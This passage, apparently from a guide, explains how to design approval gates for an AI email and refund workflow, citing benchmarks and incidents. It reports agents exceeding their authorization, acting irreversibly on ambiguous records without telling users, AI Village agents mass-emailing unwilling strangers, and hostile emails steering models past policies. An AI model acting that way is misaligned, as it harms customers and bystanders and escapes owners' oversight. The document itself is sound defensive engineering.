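The 19.2% in AuthorizationBench comes from tasks based on known failures, each containing something that pushes the agent towards the forbidden action. Most emails about a cracked lid contain nothing of the kind, so the rate doesn't apply to all of the shop's customer emails. If two of its 40 daily emails did contain such pressure, and an agent with full access to the accounts exceeded its authorization on those at the benchmark's rate, it would do so about once every two and a half days. The two emails are a guess, since none of these studies measured how often such pressure occurs in ordinary work.

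The benchmark may also understate some risks. It counts only the actions listed in each contract, so other oversteps go unrecorded. Each run is limited to five minutes, which is too short to show what happens over weeks of work. Comparisons within one study, such as between exact and vague targets, are more likely to hold in other settings than the rates are.

All of these rates also come from systems that could take actions. The shop's drafting model has no tools, so it could break a limit only in the text of the reply or the values it returns.

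The AuthorizationBench researchers also ran 30 tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. In 24.3% of these 720 combinations, at least one of the three runs went outside authorization. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of doing so, the figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)^3 ≈ 0.47,

or about 47%. The gap suggests that the same tasks tend to fail repeatedly while others rarely fail, although the sample may not match the full benchmark exactly. An owner can therefore learn something by running the workflow on her own past emails, especially the awkward ones, and noting which kinds cause trouble. The trial has to resemble real use in length as well as content. Yue's test inbox had worked for weeks, but it was too small to trigger compaction.

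## Deciding which actions wait for a person

At step 5 of the shop's workflow, a rule lets some actions proceed and holds others for the owner. Leaving that choice to the model would be risky, since the agents that Ji and colleagues tested went ahead about as often when a mistake could affect a shared system as when it would stay contained. The owner can instead choose in advance which actions need approval and have an approval gate hold them at the commit point. The gate can err by letting through an action that should have stopped (a wrong allow) or by interrupting the owner for an action she had already authorized (a wrong hold).

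### What makes an action worth stopping

OpenAI's *Operator system card* describes the safeguards on a browser-operating agent that the company released in 2025. OpenAI sorted the agent's tasks by how much they could harm the user or others, and by how easily someone could reverse the result. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses nearly the same criteria, impact and reversibility. The two can vary independently. Vogel (2026) points out in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure.

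An action in the shop can have several kinds of impact. A reply is visible outside the business, unlike a label on an order. A refund costs money. An email that quotes another customer's address harms someone outside the exchange. If a discount code sent to 5,000 past customers has a misprint, all of them get the wrong code.

A minor, routine action may also need a person's approval if the agent is guessing what the user meant. Vogel, who heads the governance organisation EqualAI, cites a Forbes report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked his AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold off when they should, would count that as a failure because the assistant picked one reading of the request without mentioning the other. An agent passes if it asks which reading the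 user intends.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give a more exact standard. The request "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits the name. The evidence establishes an assumption like this if it is true in every situation consistent with what the agent has observed, and refutes it if it is true in none of them. An agent may act only if, for every assumption behind the action, the evidence establishes it, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

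The researchers gave 36 agents 16 requests of this kind and varied what the search tool returned. The action was irreversible, so when the search returned two matching records, the agent should have asked before acting.

| What the search returned | Runs in which the agents acted |
|---|---|
| The only match | 80% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the second | 79% |
| The first of two matches, and a count of two | 54% |
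| Both matches | 20% |

Many agents therefore acted on the record they had been given even when the tool's output indicated that there was another. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted when the search returned a match count or both matches. But when the search returned only the first match, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

A more careful model could not have done better there. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's lookups return the same results whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act in both cases before it asks anything. Telling it to be cautious therefore stops good actions as often as bad ones. The remedy is a better lookup. In a retail test, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned that customer first, the earlier agents changed the wrong account in about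 a quarter of conversations. A lookup that also required the street kept task completion close to its level with one customer, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully. The shop's lookup should return every recent order from the sender's address, so that code can hold the email if more than one fits.

### Sorting the shop's actions

Huang and Zhou describe an approval gate with three stages. Code first applies rules that forbid an action outright, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends whatever is left to a person. The order matters because a refund can satisfy a rule that allows it and also one that forbids it, and the prohibition should win. For the shop, the result could look like this:

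| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's orders, save a draft | always allowed | changes nothing outside the shop |
| Send the acknowledgement that the owner wrote | always allowed | fixed text, to someone who wrote first |
| Refund up to $50 for goods that arrived damaged in the last 30 days | always allowed, up to a daily total | already authorized, with a limited loss |
| Send a newly written reply | ask, at least at first | visible outside, hard to undo |
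| Refund more than $50 | ask | outside the authorization |
| Reply or refund when two orders fit the email | ask | rests on a guess |
| Email many customers at once | never | repeats a mistake many times |
| Send one customer's details to another | never | harms a third party |
| Delete mail or order records permanently | never | impossible to undo |

Actions marked "never" are off limits only to the workflow, so the owner can still announce a sale or erase a record herself. Any unlisted action goes to her for approval, as in Huang and Zhou's scheme. For example, if a developer later adds a function for issuing gift vouchers, the workflow needs her approval to use it until she has decided which category it belongs in.

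The replies are hard to decide on because they make up most of the work. If the owner spends a minute on each of the 40 emails, she spends 40 minutes a day, and the workflow mainly saves her typing. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the replies are wrong, how much harm a wrong one does, and how many of the wrong ones she would notice.

### When asking is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It estimated from the text how likely the user was to want this help. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value.

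Let *q* be the probability that the user wants the action, and write *u*(act, wanted) for the value of acting when the user wants it, and so on. The expected value of acting is

*q* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(act, unwanted),

and the expected value of waiting is

*q* · *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(wait, unwanted).

If *q* is the probability that the user wants an action, acting is better than not acting when *q* exceeds *h* / (*g* + *h*), where *g* is what the user gains from a wanted action and *h* is the harm from an unwanted one. An action that does nine times as much harm when unwanted as good when wanted needs *q* above 90%. Asking the user first is usually worse than taking a wanted action at once and better than taking an unwanted one, so it is the best choice when *q* is between one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

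Horvitz has no term for a person who says yes to a wrong action. A simplified version for the approval gate can include one. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *c* the cost of asking, and *r* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. Acting without asking has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking costs *c* and still lets through the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is better when

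*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *L* is $60, made up of a $50 refund to the wrong customer and $10 of the owner's time to sort it out, and *c* is $0.50, or one minute at $30 an hour. If the owner catches 90% of errors, asking is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.50 / (0.9 × 60), or about 0.9%. In the earlier illustration, a check reduced the share of bad drafts from 5% to 1.1%, so asking about the drafts that passed would still be just worthwhile.

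The formula leaves out wrong refusals. If the reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the correct actions, and each of those refusals causes a loss of *d*, the gain from asking has to exceed *c* + (1 − *p*)*fd*. The burden of asking can vary too. Horvitz notes that an interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so a question asked after the owner closes the shop may be less disruptive than one asked during a sale.

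The owner also has to estimate *p*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.9%, she would have to check about 320 actions carefully, or eight days of email, and find no errors. A developer's claims about its model are of limited help. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive actions such as unauthorized transactions. This is a reason to expect a lower *p*, but OpenAI tested its own model, and the shop's error rate also depends on its records and customers.

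### When the reviewer misses most errors

A catch rate of 90% assumes careful reading. Researchers have also measured a rate of 13.6% among human reviewers. At that rate, the threshold for *p* rises to 0.50 / (0.136 × 60), or about 6%. Asking a person to review the illustrative drafts would then cost more than it saved, even if no check had run and 5% of them were bad.

Suppose that 2% of a day's 40 actions are wrong and each wrong one costs $60, for an expected loss of $48. Asking the owner about every action takes $20 worth of the owner's time. An attentive owner prevents about $43 of the loss, and an inattentive one about $6.50.

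It doesn't follow that an inattentive owner should let everything through. The third option is for the workflow to leave the action to her, so that she does it by hand. Let *v* be what she saves when the workflow does the job correctly. If she handles the cases she takes over without error, asking is better than doing the job herself as long as

*p* < (*v* − *c*) / (*v* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

With *v* at $5 and the other values unchanged, the best choice depends on *p* as follows:

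| Reviewer | Act without asking | Ask | Leave it to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | below 0.9% | 0.9% to 41% | above 41% |
| Catches 13.6% | below 6.1% | 6.1% to 7.9% | above 7.9% |
| No reviewer | below 7.7% | – | above 7.7% |

When reviewers are inattentive, the range of error probabilities at which a workflow should ask for approval narrows from both ends. At the low end, approvals catch too few bad actions to justify the time they take. At the high end, too many bad actions get past the reviewer, so the workflow shouldn't attempt them. For example, an action with a 20% chance of being wrong is suitable for approval by an attentive owner but not by one who clicks through.

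Prevention is therefore worth more relative to approval when the reviewer is weak. Halving *L*, or halving *p* with a better check, removes half of the expected loss whether or not anyone is paying attention, whereas approval at *r* = 0.136 removes less than a seventh. Prevention also doesn't take a minute of the owner's time per email.

The number of requests can change *r*. Huang and Zhou warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts approve them by reflex. If the owner catches 90% of errors when she sees four requests a day, she may catch far fewer when she sees 40. Moving safe actions to "always allowed" therefore also protects her attention for the rest. The formula averages losses over many small cases, so an action that could close the shop if it went wrong belongs under "never", even if its expected cost is small.

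### Stops in longer tasks

Horvitz's rule applies to one decision at a time. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method for placing several confirmations within one task.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that mostly let users check only the finished work. When the result looked wrong, the participants went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Each check takes time, but it may reduce searching and redoing later. The method works backwards from the end of the task, adds up the expected time for every possible position of the next check, and selects the schedule with the lowest total.

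In an example with five steps, the first two succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Each check, inspection or repeated step takes one unit of time. After the first step, the method places checks after steps 2 and 3, then runs the last two steps without a check between them. It concentrates checks where errors are likely and much of the later work depends on the result.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks and seven preferred the check at the end.

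Six of the seven tasks that each person supervised contained an error, so the saving would be smaller with an agent that is usually right. The method also assumes that a check always reveals whether the work so far is correct (*r* = 1), but in the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

The calculation includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo a step. The shop's workflow can look up an order again, but a second email doesn't replace the first. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy. In the shop, an early check on which order the customer means would save a wasted draft, but the workflow would still need to stop just before a $400 refund.

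### Making a mistake cheaper

Some changes to the workflow reduce *L*, which makes asking less necessary. If a wrong action costs $5 instead of $60, the threshold for asking rises from 0.9% to about 11% with an attentive reviewer. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong actions, it rises to about 74%, so asking is almost never worthwhile. The expected daily loss in the example above falls from $48 to $4 without any review.

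Saving a reply as a draft does almost no harm if the text is wrong. The owner still has to read it before she sends it, so *c* remains. If she doesn't read it, the draft stays in the folder and the customer waits, whereas an email that the workflow sends by default goes out whether or not anyone has read it.

Delayed sending has the opposite default. The workflow queues the reply for, say, 30 minutes and sends it unless somebody stops it. This delays the commit point and gives new information time to arrive, such as a second email from the customer saying that she mixed up two orders. It also limits the damage from a fault that affects every message, since one alarm can stop the whole queue. But a delay protects only against errors that someone notices in time. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, which took a median of 70 days to come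 to light. Incidents that reach such a list are probably harder to spot than a wrong price, but a 30-minute delay would have done little to prevent most of them.

Soft deletion suits errors that take longer to notice. The workflow marks a message as deleted and hides it, but the system erases it only after a month or more. Until then, a message deleted by mistake can be restored. Because the shop keeps personal data longer this way, the owner has to permanently delete a customer's data by hand when the customer asks for erasure.

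Caps limit the damage when the same mistake repeats. Suppose the shop normally refunds about $80 a day and sets a daily cap of $150. A fault that approved every request would then cost at most $150 before the gate began to hold refunds for the owner. Each order's total refunds should also be capped, or a customer could obtain $90 in two refunds of $45. To catch this, the gate must check each refund together with earlier ones. Huang and Zhou place rate limits and budget caps around an agent for the same reason, because individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination.

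Horvitz recommends another substitute, which is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. Similarly, if two orders fit a customer's email, the shop's workflow can send a fixed sentence asking which one she means. This email also goes to someone outside the shop, but a needless question does far less harm than refunding the wrong order.

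Making an action reversible can also change how a model behaves. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing their action, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted in runs where the search had counted a second match, and 11 of them told the user about that match in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't know an action is doubtful has no reason to undo it. The shop's code, rather than its model, should therefore send the owner a daily list of every refund, deletion and queued reply, with the deadline for reversing each one.

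### What developers prescribe

OpenAI required Operator to get explicit confirmation before actions such as making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Computer use*, advises keeping a human in the loop for "high-impact actions". That phrase can cover cases that a list would miss, but it leaves each developer to decide whether a $38 refund, for example, is high-impact.

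Anthropic's wording for its small-business package is easier to turn into code, because a developer can tell from a function's name whether it "sends, posts, or pays". Huang and Zhou list five settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ranging from a default that asks before every dangerous action to one that turns off the prompts. Google's advice to review drafts by hand applies to text that leaves the organisation.

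Applied as written, each of these rules would stop the reply about the kettle, because it is an email to somebody outside the shop. OpenAI's Operator rule and Anthropic's would also stop the refund, even though the owner has authorized refunds of that size. The rules make sense as starting points, because a company that sells to thousands of businesses doesn't know *p* or *L* for any of them, and a new user doesn't know them either. After a few hundred replies, the shop's owner knows more than the developer did and can move a group of actions, such as replies that only give a delivery date from the record, to "always allowed".

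Developers also train models to ask clarifying questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* guide, the model is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result. The guide warns that the model may therefore stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. A model may well detect an ambiguous request that no rule anticipated. Its questions don't replace the gate, however, because a model that detects no ambiguity won't ask, while the gate holds a $400 refund either way.

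### Costs that fall on the recipient

The owner's estimate of *L* tends to include only her own losses. She may have to compensate a customer for some losses, as the airline did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but she bears no loss when someone spends a minute on an unwanted email.

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, shows what can happen when nobody considers these drawbacks. The project gives AI agents goals, their own computers and email accounts, and a shared chat. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' own account, reproduces the message they sent to ten agents on 22 December 2025. The organisers asked for as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week, and said that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

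The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators. The developer Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, complained. The page also has a day-by-day summary written by a Claude model, with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. According to this summary, one agent had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, but the agents had received only one confirmed positive response.

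On Christmas Day, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received an email from Claude Opus 4.5 and responded publicly with fury. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's logs. The model found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and, about six minutes later, reported that the email had been sent. It had verified that it clicked "Send", that a confirmation appeared, and that the number of messages in the "sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59, but none of these checks addressed whether Pike wanted the email.

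Willison objected mainly to letting agents email strangers without human review. Review might have stopped the emails, but only if the reviewer had seen them as Pike did. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the time wasted was probably "pretty minimal" and that people had reacted more negatively than the organisers would have predicted. An organiser with that expectation could have read the polite and largely accurate message to Pike and approved it. The organisers' own *L* was close to zero, so under the asking rule they would not have checked at all. Yet if 300 recipients had each lost a minute, they would have lost five hours in total.

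The organisers then told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Binksmith said they should probably have done so earlier, when agents working on a different goal began writing to organisations. Willison first thought switching off the agents' email accounts would be safer than an instruction. He then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could sign up for another account, so the organisers needed the instruction as well.

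The shop can enforce the same limit in code, because its drafting model has no browser and the wrapper takes the recipient from the order record. One more condition would restrict sending to customers whose own email is still unanswered. The customer with the cracked kettle has asked for a reply, but the 5,000 past customers who might receive a discount code have not. At ten seconds each, they would spend about 14 hours on it in total. The owner may still decide to send it, but that approval doesn't mean the recipients have agreed to receive it.

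## How the pause for approval works

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle also asks for the $14 she paid for delivery. The refund then comes to $52, which is above the owner's $50 limit, so the rule at step 5 sends it to the owner for approval. The approval gate has to hold the payment until the owner answers and, if she approves, make exactly the payment she approved, only once.

### The algorithm

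The gate is code between the workflow and the functions that send mail and pay money:

```text
 1  put the tool call in a fixed form and give it an ID
 2  look up its rule: allow, ask or never
 3  if the rule is "never": refuse, record, stop
 4  if the rule is "ask":
 5      save the call, its hash, the workflow's state and an expiry time
 6      show the call to the owner and wait
 7      if she edits it: go to 1 with the edited call
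 8      if she rejects it, or the time runs out: record, stop
 9      if the call about to run has a different hash,
        or the facts behind it have changed: record, stop
10  execute the call once, with its ID as the idempotency key
11  record the call, the answer, who gave it, when, and the result
```

To refund the kettle, the workflow calls the refund function with order 20418 and $52. The gate intercepts the call, puts the fields in a fixed order and converts the amount to cents, so that 52.0 and 52.00 don't count as different refunds. The reply that mentions the refund is a separate tool call. The gate holds this call too, and the owner sees both together.

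The gate then computes a hash, a short string derived from the whole call. If even one character of the call changes, the hash changes too. Once the gate has saved the call and the workflow's state, the program can shut down. At four o'clock the owner approves the request on her phone. The gate loads the saved state, compares the hashes, looks up the order again and issues the refund. When the payment service confirms the refund, the gate sends the reply.

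If the owner removes the delivery charge instead, the edited call goes back to line 1. A refund of $38 is within her limit and needs no further approval, but the reply still has the old amount, $52. The corrected reply has to go back through the output check at step 4, and she has to approve it.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

The model can propose an action, but it must not decide whether the gate applies, because a hostile email could cause it to skip the gate. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, applies the same reasoning to the rule in line 2. It tells developers to classify risk with fixed rules, because a model that reads untrusted content may be misled into marking a request as low-risk. A model may suggest a risk level, provided fixed rules check it.

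Santos-Grueiro tested how often models choose an unauthorized action, which takes a protected value directly from text an attacker could write, over an authorized one. Four openly available models chose the unauthorized action in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and in 67 when the prompt stated the policy. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 85 of 400 cases, and in none when the prompt stated the policy. Stating the policy helped, but an attacker can keep trying new wording, and only a gate outside the model stops the action when the instruction fails.

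A developer can unintentionally leave the approval decision to the model. AWS's example for AgentCore, its current service for running agents, defines a function called *approve_purchase* that the agent calls to request a person's approval. The call goes to the developer's own code, which can then ask someone. If the agent also has a payment function, it can call that directly and skip the request. The example enforces approval only if the code that receives the approval also makes the purchase, and nothing else can make it.

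A rule in code can also fail. Symfony, a web application framework, lets a developer's code inspect every tool call before it runs. But the sample policy in Symfony's *Human in the Loop* allows any function whose name contains "read", "get", "list" or one of a few similar words, so it would allow a function called *email_mailing_list* to run without human approval. Listing the exact names of allowed functions avoids this.

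### Changes during the wait

The content can change after the owner approves it. An employee may correct a sentence in the saved draft or replace the file behind an attachment's name. The hash should therefore cover the recipient's full address, the body and the contents of each attached file. A contact's name isn't enough, because it can later point to a different address. The "approve" button should also send back the hash of the version on the owner's screen, so that her approval can't apply to a version she never saw. Comparing hashes only helps if the program that can alter the draft can't also alter the saved hash.

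The facts can change too, as when the bank reverses the original charge before the refund goes out. LangChain advises developers to recheck outside facts such as price, stock and policy after a long pause. For the refund, the gate should check whether anyone has already paid it, whether the customer has written again, and whether the owner has withdrawn her approval.

These checks cover only the changes the developer thought of, so the approval should also expire. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sets a seven-day limit in an example about business expenses. A day is probably enough for the shop, since a customer who has waited longer may have asked her bank for the money. A short gap remains between the last check and the payment. If the payment service refuses to refund more than the customer paid, the gap can't lead to a second full refund through that service.

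### Executing once

Some systems repeat earlier work when they resume. LangChain's framework LangGraph divides a workflow into nodes, functions that each do one part of the job. A developer pauses a node by calling *interrupt*. When the answer arrives, LangGraph reruns the node from the beginning instead of continuing from that line. If a node issues the refund and then asks the owner about the reply, her answer causes a second refund.

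If one node calls the model and then asks for approval, it runs again after the owner approves the draft. It calls the model again and may get a different draft, which it then sends. A developer named Setu described a similar problem in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum about nodes whose work was meant to run once so that a person could verify it. The only remedy Setu knew was to split each node in two, which Setu said "feels like ceremony". LangChain recommends separate nodes where possible, with actions that affect the outside world placed after the pause. The hash comparison in line 9 would also detect the new draft.

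To prevent repeated payments, whatever their cause, the gate sends an ID called an idempotency key with the request. If the payment service has already handled a request with the same key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. The gate should build the key from the customer's message and the type of action. If it generated a random key on each attempt, a workflow that crashed and restarted would send a new key and pay twice.

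Mail services often don't accept such keys. The shop can write "sending" in its own log before it calls the mail service and "sent" afterwards. If the program crashes between the two entries, the log doesn't show whether the email went out. The workflow can then retry and risk a duplicate, or stop and risk leaving the customer without a reply. For a reply about a kettle, a duplicate is the smaller problem. For a payment without a key, the workflow should stop and leave the case to the owner.

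### Silence and unclear answers

If the owner doesn't answer, the gate must treat this as a refusal. AWS recommends blocking the action when nobody responds in time. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says the same, though only for cybersecurity work. Without a time limit, the customer may wait for weeks while the request sits unread. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. The shop has no manager, so an expired request should go back into the owner's queue as an unanswered email.

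Official sample code can let an action proceed without approval if a developer copies it unchanged. One of Cloudflare's examples treats an empty answer as a timeout and stops. A longer example on the same page omits this check, so if a timeout does return an empty answer, the code processes the expense after seven days without a reply. OpenAI's short example prints each request and then approves it without asking anyone. The last two examples only demonstrate the functions, but a developer has to notice the missing checks.

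A reply in a chat can also be unclear. Suppose the gate shows "Refund $52 for order 20418?" and the owner writes "ok, but not the delivery". If a model treats this as a yes, the refund will be $14 too high. She may also type "yes" to a different question while two requests are waiting. The gate should accept only a fixed value that comes with the ID of one request, and treat anything else as if she hadn't answered. Buttons are the easiest way to do this.

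Code can mishandle even a fixed value. Unless the developer specifies what form the answer must take, LangGraph passes on whatever it receives. In Python, a test such as *if answer* treats any non-empty text as true, including the word "no".

The answer also has to come from the owner, through a channel that customers can't write to. If she approved refunds by emailing the inbox that the workflow reads, anyone who forged her address could approve them too. AWS recommends showing the details on the same signed-in page where the reviewer approves or refuses, and recording who answered and when. Cloudflare's sample table for these records accepts only "approved" and "rejected". The shop would have to add "expired", and should store the hash to show which version the owner approved.

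### Three implementations

Amazon Bedrock Agents, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph can all pause for approval, but they leave different parts of the algorithm to the developer. Bedrock has two types of pause.

| | Bedrock: user confirmation | Bedrock: return of control | LangGraph: *interrupt* | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer sets it | per action | per group of actions | anywhere in the code | per tool, always or by a rule |
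| Possible answers | confirm or deny | whatever the application offers | any value, with an optional format | approve or reject |
| What executes the action | Bedrock's agent | the application | the developer's node | the SDK |
| After the answer | the agent continues | the application returns the result | the node runs again from the start | the saved run continues |
| Time limit | left to the application | left to the application | none | left to the application |

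When user confirmation is enabled, Bedrock returns the proposed function, its arguments and a unique ID to the application, which asks the user for a decision. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the application sends the answer back in a separate field as CONFIRM or DENY, so no model has to interpret a written reply. The owner can't change the amount, though. To refund only the kettle, she would have to deny the request and start again.

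With return of control, the agent prepares the call but doesn't run it. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes how the application runs the function and sends back the result with the same ID. The user can edit the call before it runs, which creates a new risk. In an example from AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an employee asks for three days' leave. The agent checks her balance of five days and returns a form, in which she changes the three days to 100. The agent doesn't check again, so the application has to reject the request. This is why line 7 of the algorithm sends edited calls back to line 1.

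Bedrock Agents closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, but existing customers can still use it. For new work, AWS recommends AgentCore, where functions like *approve_purchase* replace return of control.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, lets the developer write the approval rule next to each tool. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the rule can depend on the arguments, so the shop's $50 limit would take one line. When a call needs approval, the SDK returns it to the application unexecuted, along with the state of the run. The application can store that state as text and continue the same run later, even after days. If the owner rejects the call, she can attach a message such as "without delivery". The model receives the message and may propose a new call, which the rule also checks.

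Long waits for approval cause problems when the developer updates the software before the run resumes. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and keeping the old version of the library installed beside the new one. It is easier for the shop to let pending requests expire before an update. OpenAI also warns that the saved state can contain any secrets the developer put in the run's context, such as a password.

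The SDK also has an option to keep approving the same tool for the rest of the run. If the owner used it for the $52 refund, a $400 refund later in the same run would go through without the owner being asked. The shop starts a new run for each email, so the approval would cover only that email, but if an agent handled a week's mail in one run, it would cover every later refund in that mail. Symfony's example similarly stores an "always" answer by tool name. AWS advises against approvals this broad and recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments.

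LangChain's *interrupt* is the most flexible of these, because the developer can place it at any line and accept any answer, including edited text, but this flexibility also allows more mistakes. LangGraph pauses a node by raising an exception, the mechanism that programs use to report errors. If the surrounding code catches every error, the pause never reaches LangGraph and the node keeps running. LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within a node. If a node asks about two refunds and the order has changed when it runs again, the owner's approval of one can be applied to the other.

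All of these systems use an ID to match each answer to its question. But the ID doesn't show whether somebody has replaced an attachment in the meantime, so the developer still has to add the hash, the check of the facts and the idempotency key.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity, or CXI (July 2026), is a much stricter gate. In the simple algorithm, one yes from the owner covers the whole call. CXI requires separate authority for each protected field, for the effect of the action, and for running it at this moment. The check has six steps:

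1. Put the proposed action in a fixed form, called a manifest, together with the current policy and the state of the system it will change.
2. Check each protected field. The source of its value must have authority for that particular field.
3. Check the effect. Where the receiving system interprets the content, as a database does with a command, the authorization covers the change that the command will make.
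4. Check whether this action may run now. This covers retries, batches and scheduled runs as well as the first attempt.
5. Use up a single-use permission tied to the manifest, in exchange for a permit to execute.
6. Execute the action through the one route that the gate controls.

In the shop, the order record could authorize the $52 payment but not the recipient of a different email. The word "approved" in a customer's message could not fill the approval field, which accepted only a reference the approval system had issued for that action. An email asking the workflow to "try again if the payment fails" could not authorize a second attempt. If anyone changed the amount after the checks, the manifest would no longer match and the payment would fail.

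Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on AgentDojo and on 400 tasks in which an agent had to change a software project. In the software tasks, 231 runs (58%) finished safely. In 73, the gate could not read the model's output, and in 61, the change was not authorized. In the other 35, the agent made an authorized change that didn't solve the task. No unauthorized field, effect or call got through in any of the 400 runs or in the 204 actions that CXI allowed on AgentDojo.

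These zeros mainly show that the gate works as designed, because a run counts as a breach only if it breaks the policy written for the task, and the gate enforces that same policy. If a policy did not protect the recipient, an email could go to a stranger without being recorded as a breach. In a separate audit of 40 tasks, all passed the gate, but 11 still needed a person's review, for example because a test was missing.

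The full system stopped all 20 attacks in a constructed set and allowed all 6 legitimate actions. Results for other versions show what each part contributes. A version that checked where each argument came from stopped 12 attacks. A version with limits on each field but no record of used permissions stopped 10, and one with that record but no check on the fields stopped 8. Santos-Grueiro built the attacks to cover different weaknesses, so the counts don't predict how many real attacks each version would stop.

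Another test used deliberately repeated or altered requests, in 10 scenarios with 29 attempts to use a permission. CXI rejected 19 attempts, recognised two as repeats, and executed nothing twice. Preventing double execution still depends on the outside service recognising a repeated request, as it does with idempotency keys.

The checks add little computing time. On models the researcher ran himself, preparing the restrictions on the protected fields took about 0.16 milliseconds per case. With commercial models, CXI uses separate calls to read the untrusted text and to fill the fields. With these models, a full request on AgentDojo took 9 to 15 seconds, a delay that a customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice.

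Writing the policy is the larger burden. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields and write 141 tests for 24 functions, or about six of each per function. The first audit of these policies found 18 problems, nine of them serious. In some places the policies accepted approval in ordinary language, and in others they classified text as harmless even though it could change a system's behaviour. Someone less familiar with the method would probably make more mistakes.

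At the same rate, the shop's two functions, which send mail and pay refunds, would need about a dozen tests. A developer could write them in an afternoon, and much of the separation already exists because code fills the control fields from the order record. The whole system would suit a company whose agents change software or databases, but the shop can borrow the single-use permission and the rule that only the approval system can fill the approval field.

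## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

If the owner approves a $52 refund, the gate ensures that the shop pays exactly that refund, once, but not that she noticed the customer's second order or read past the first line of the reply. The protection the pause gives the shop depends on the share of wrong actions she refuses, *r* in the earlier cost calculation. Estimates of *r* range from about 5% to more than 80%, depending on what people review, how often they review it and what the screen shows them.

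### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

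The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, which is the catch rate used in the earlier calculation. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many saw the command that late.

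For the shop, a fall of this size could remove the reason for asking at all. In the earlier calculation, asking was the best choice only between two error rates, and these meet when

*r* = *c*/*v* + *c*/*L*.

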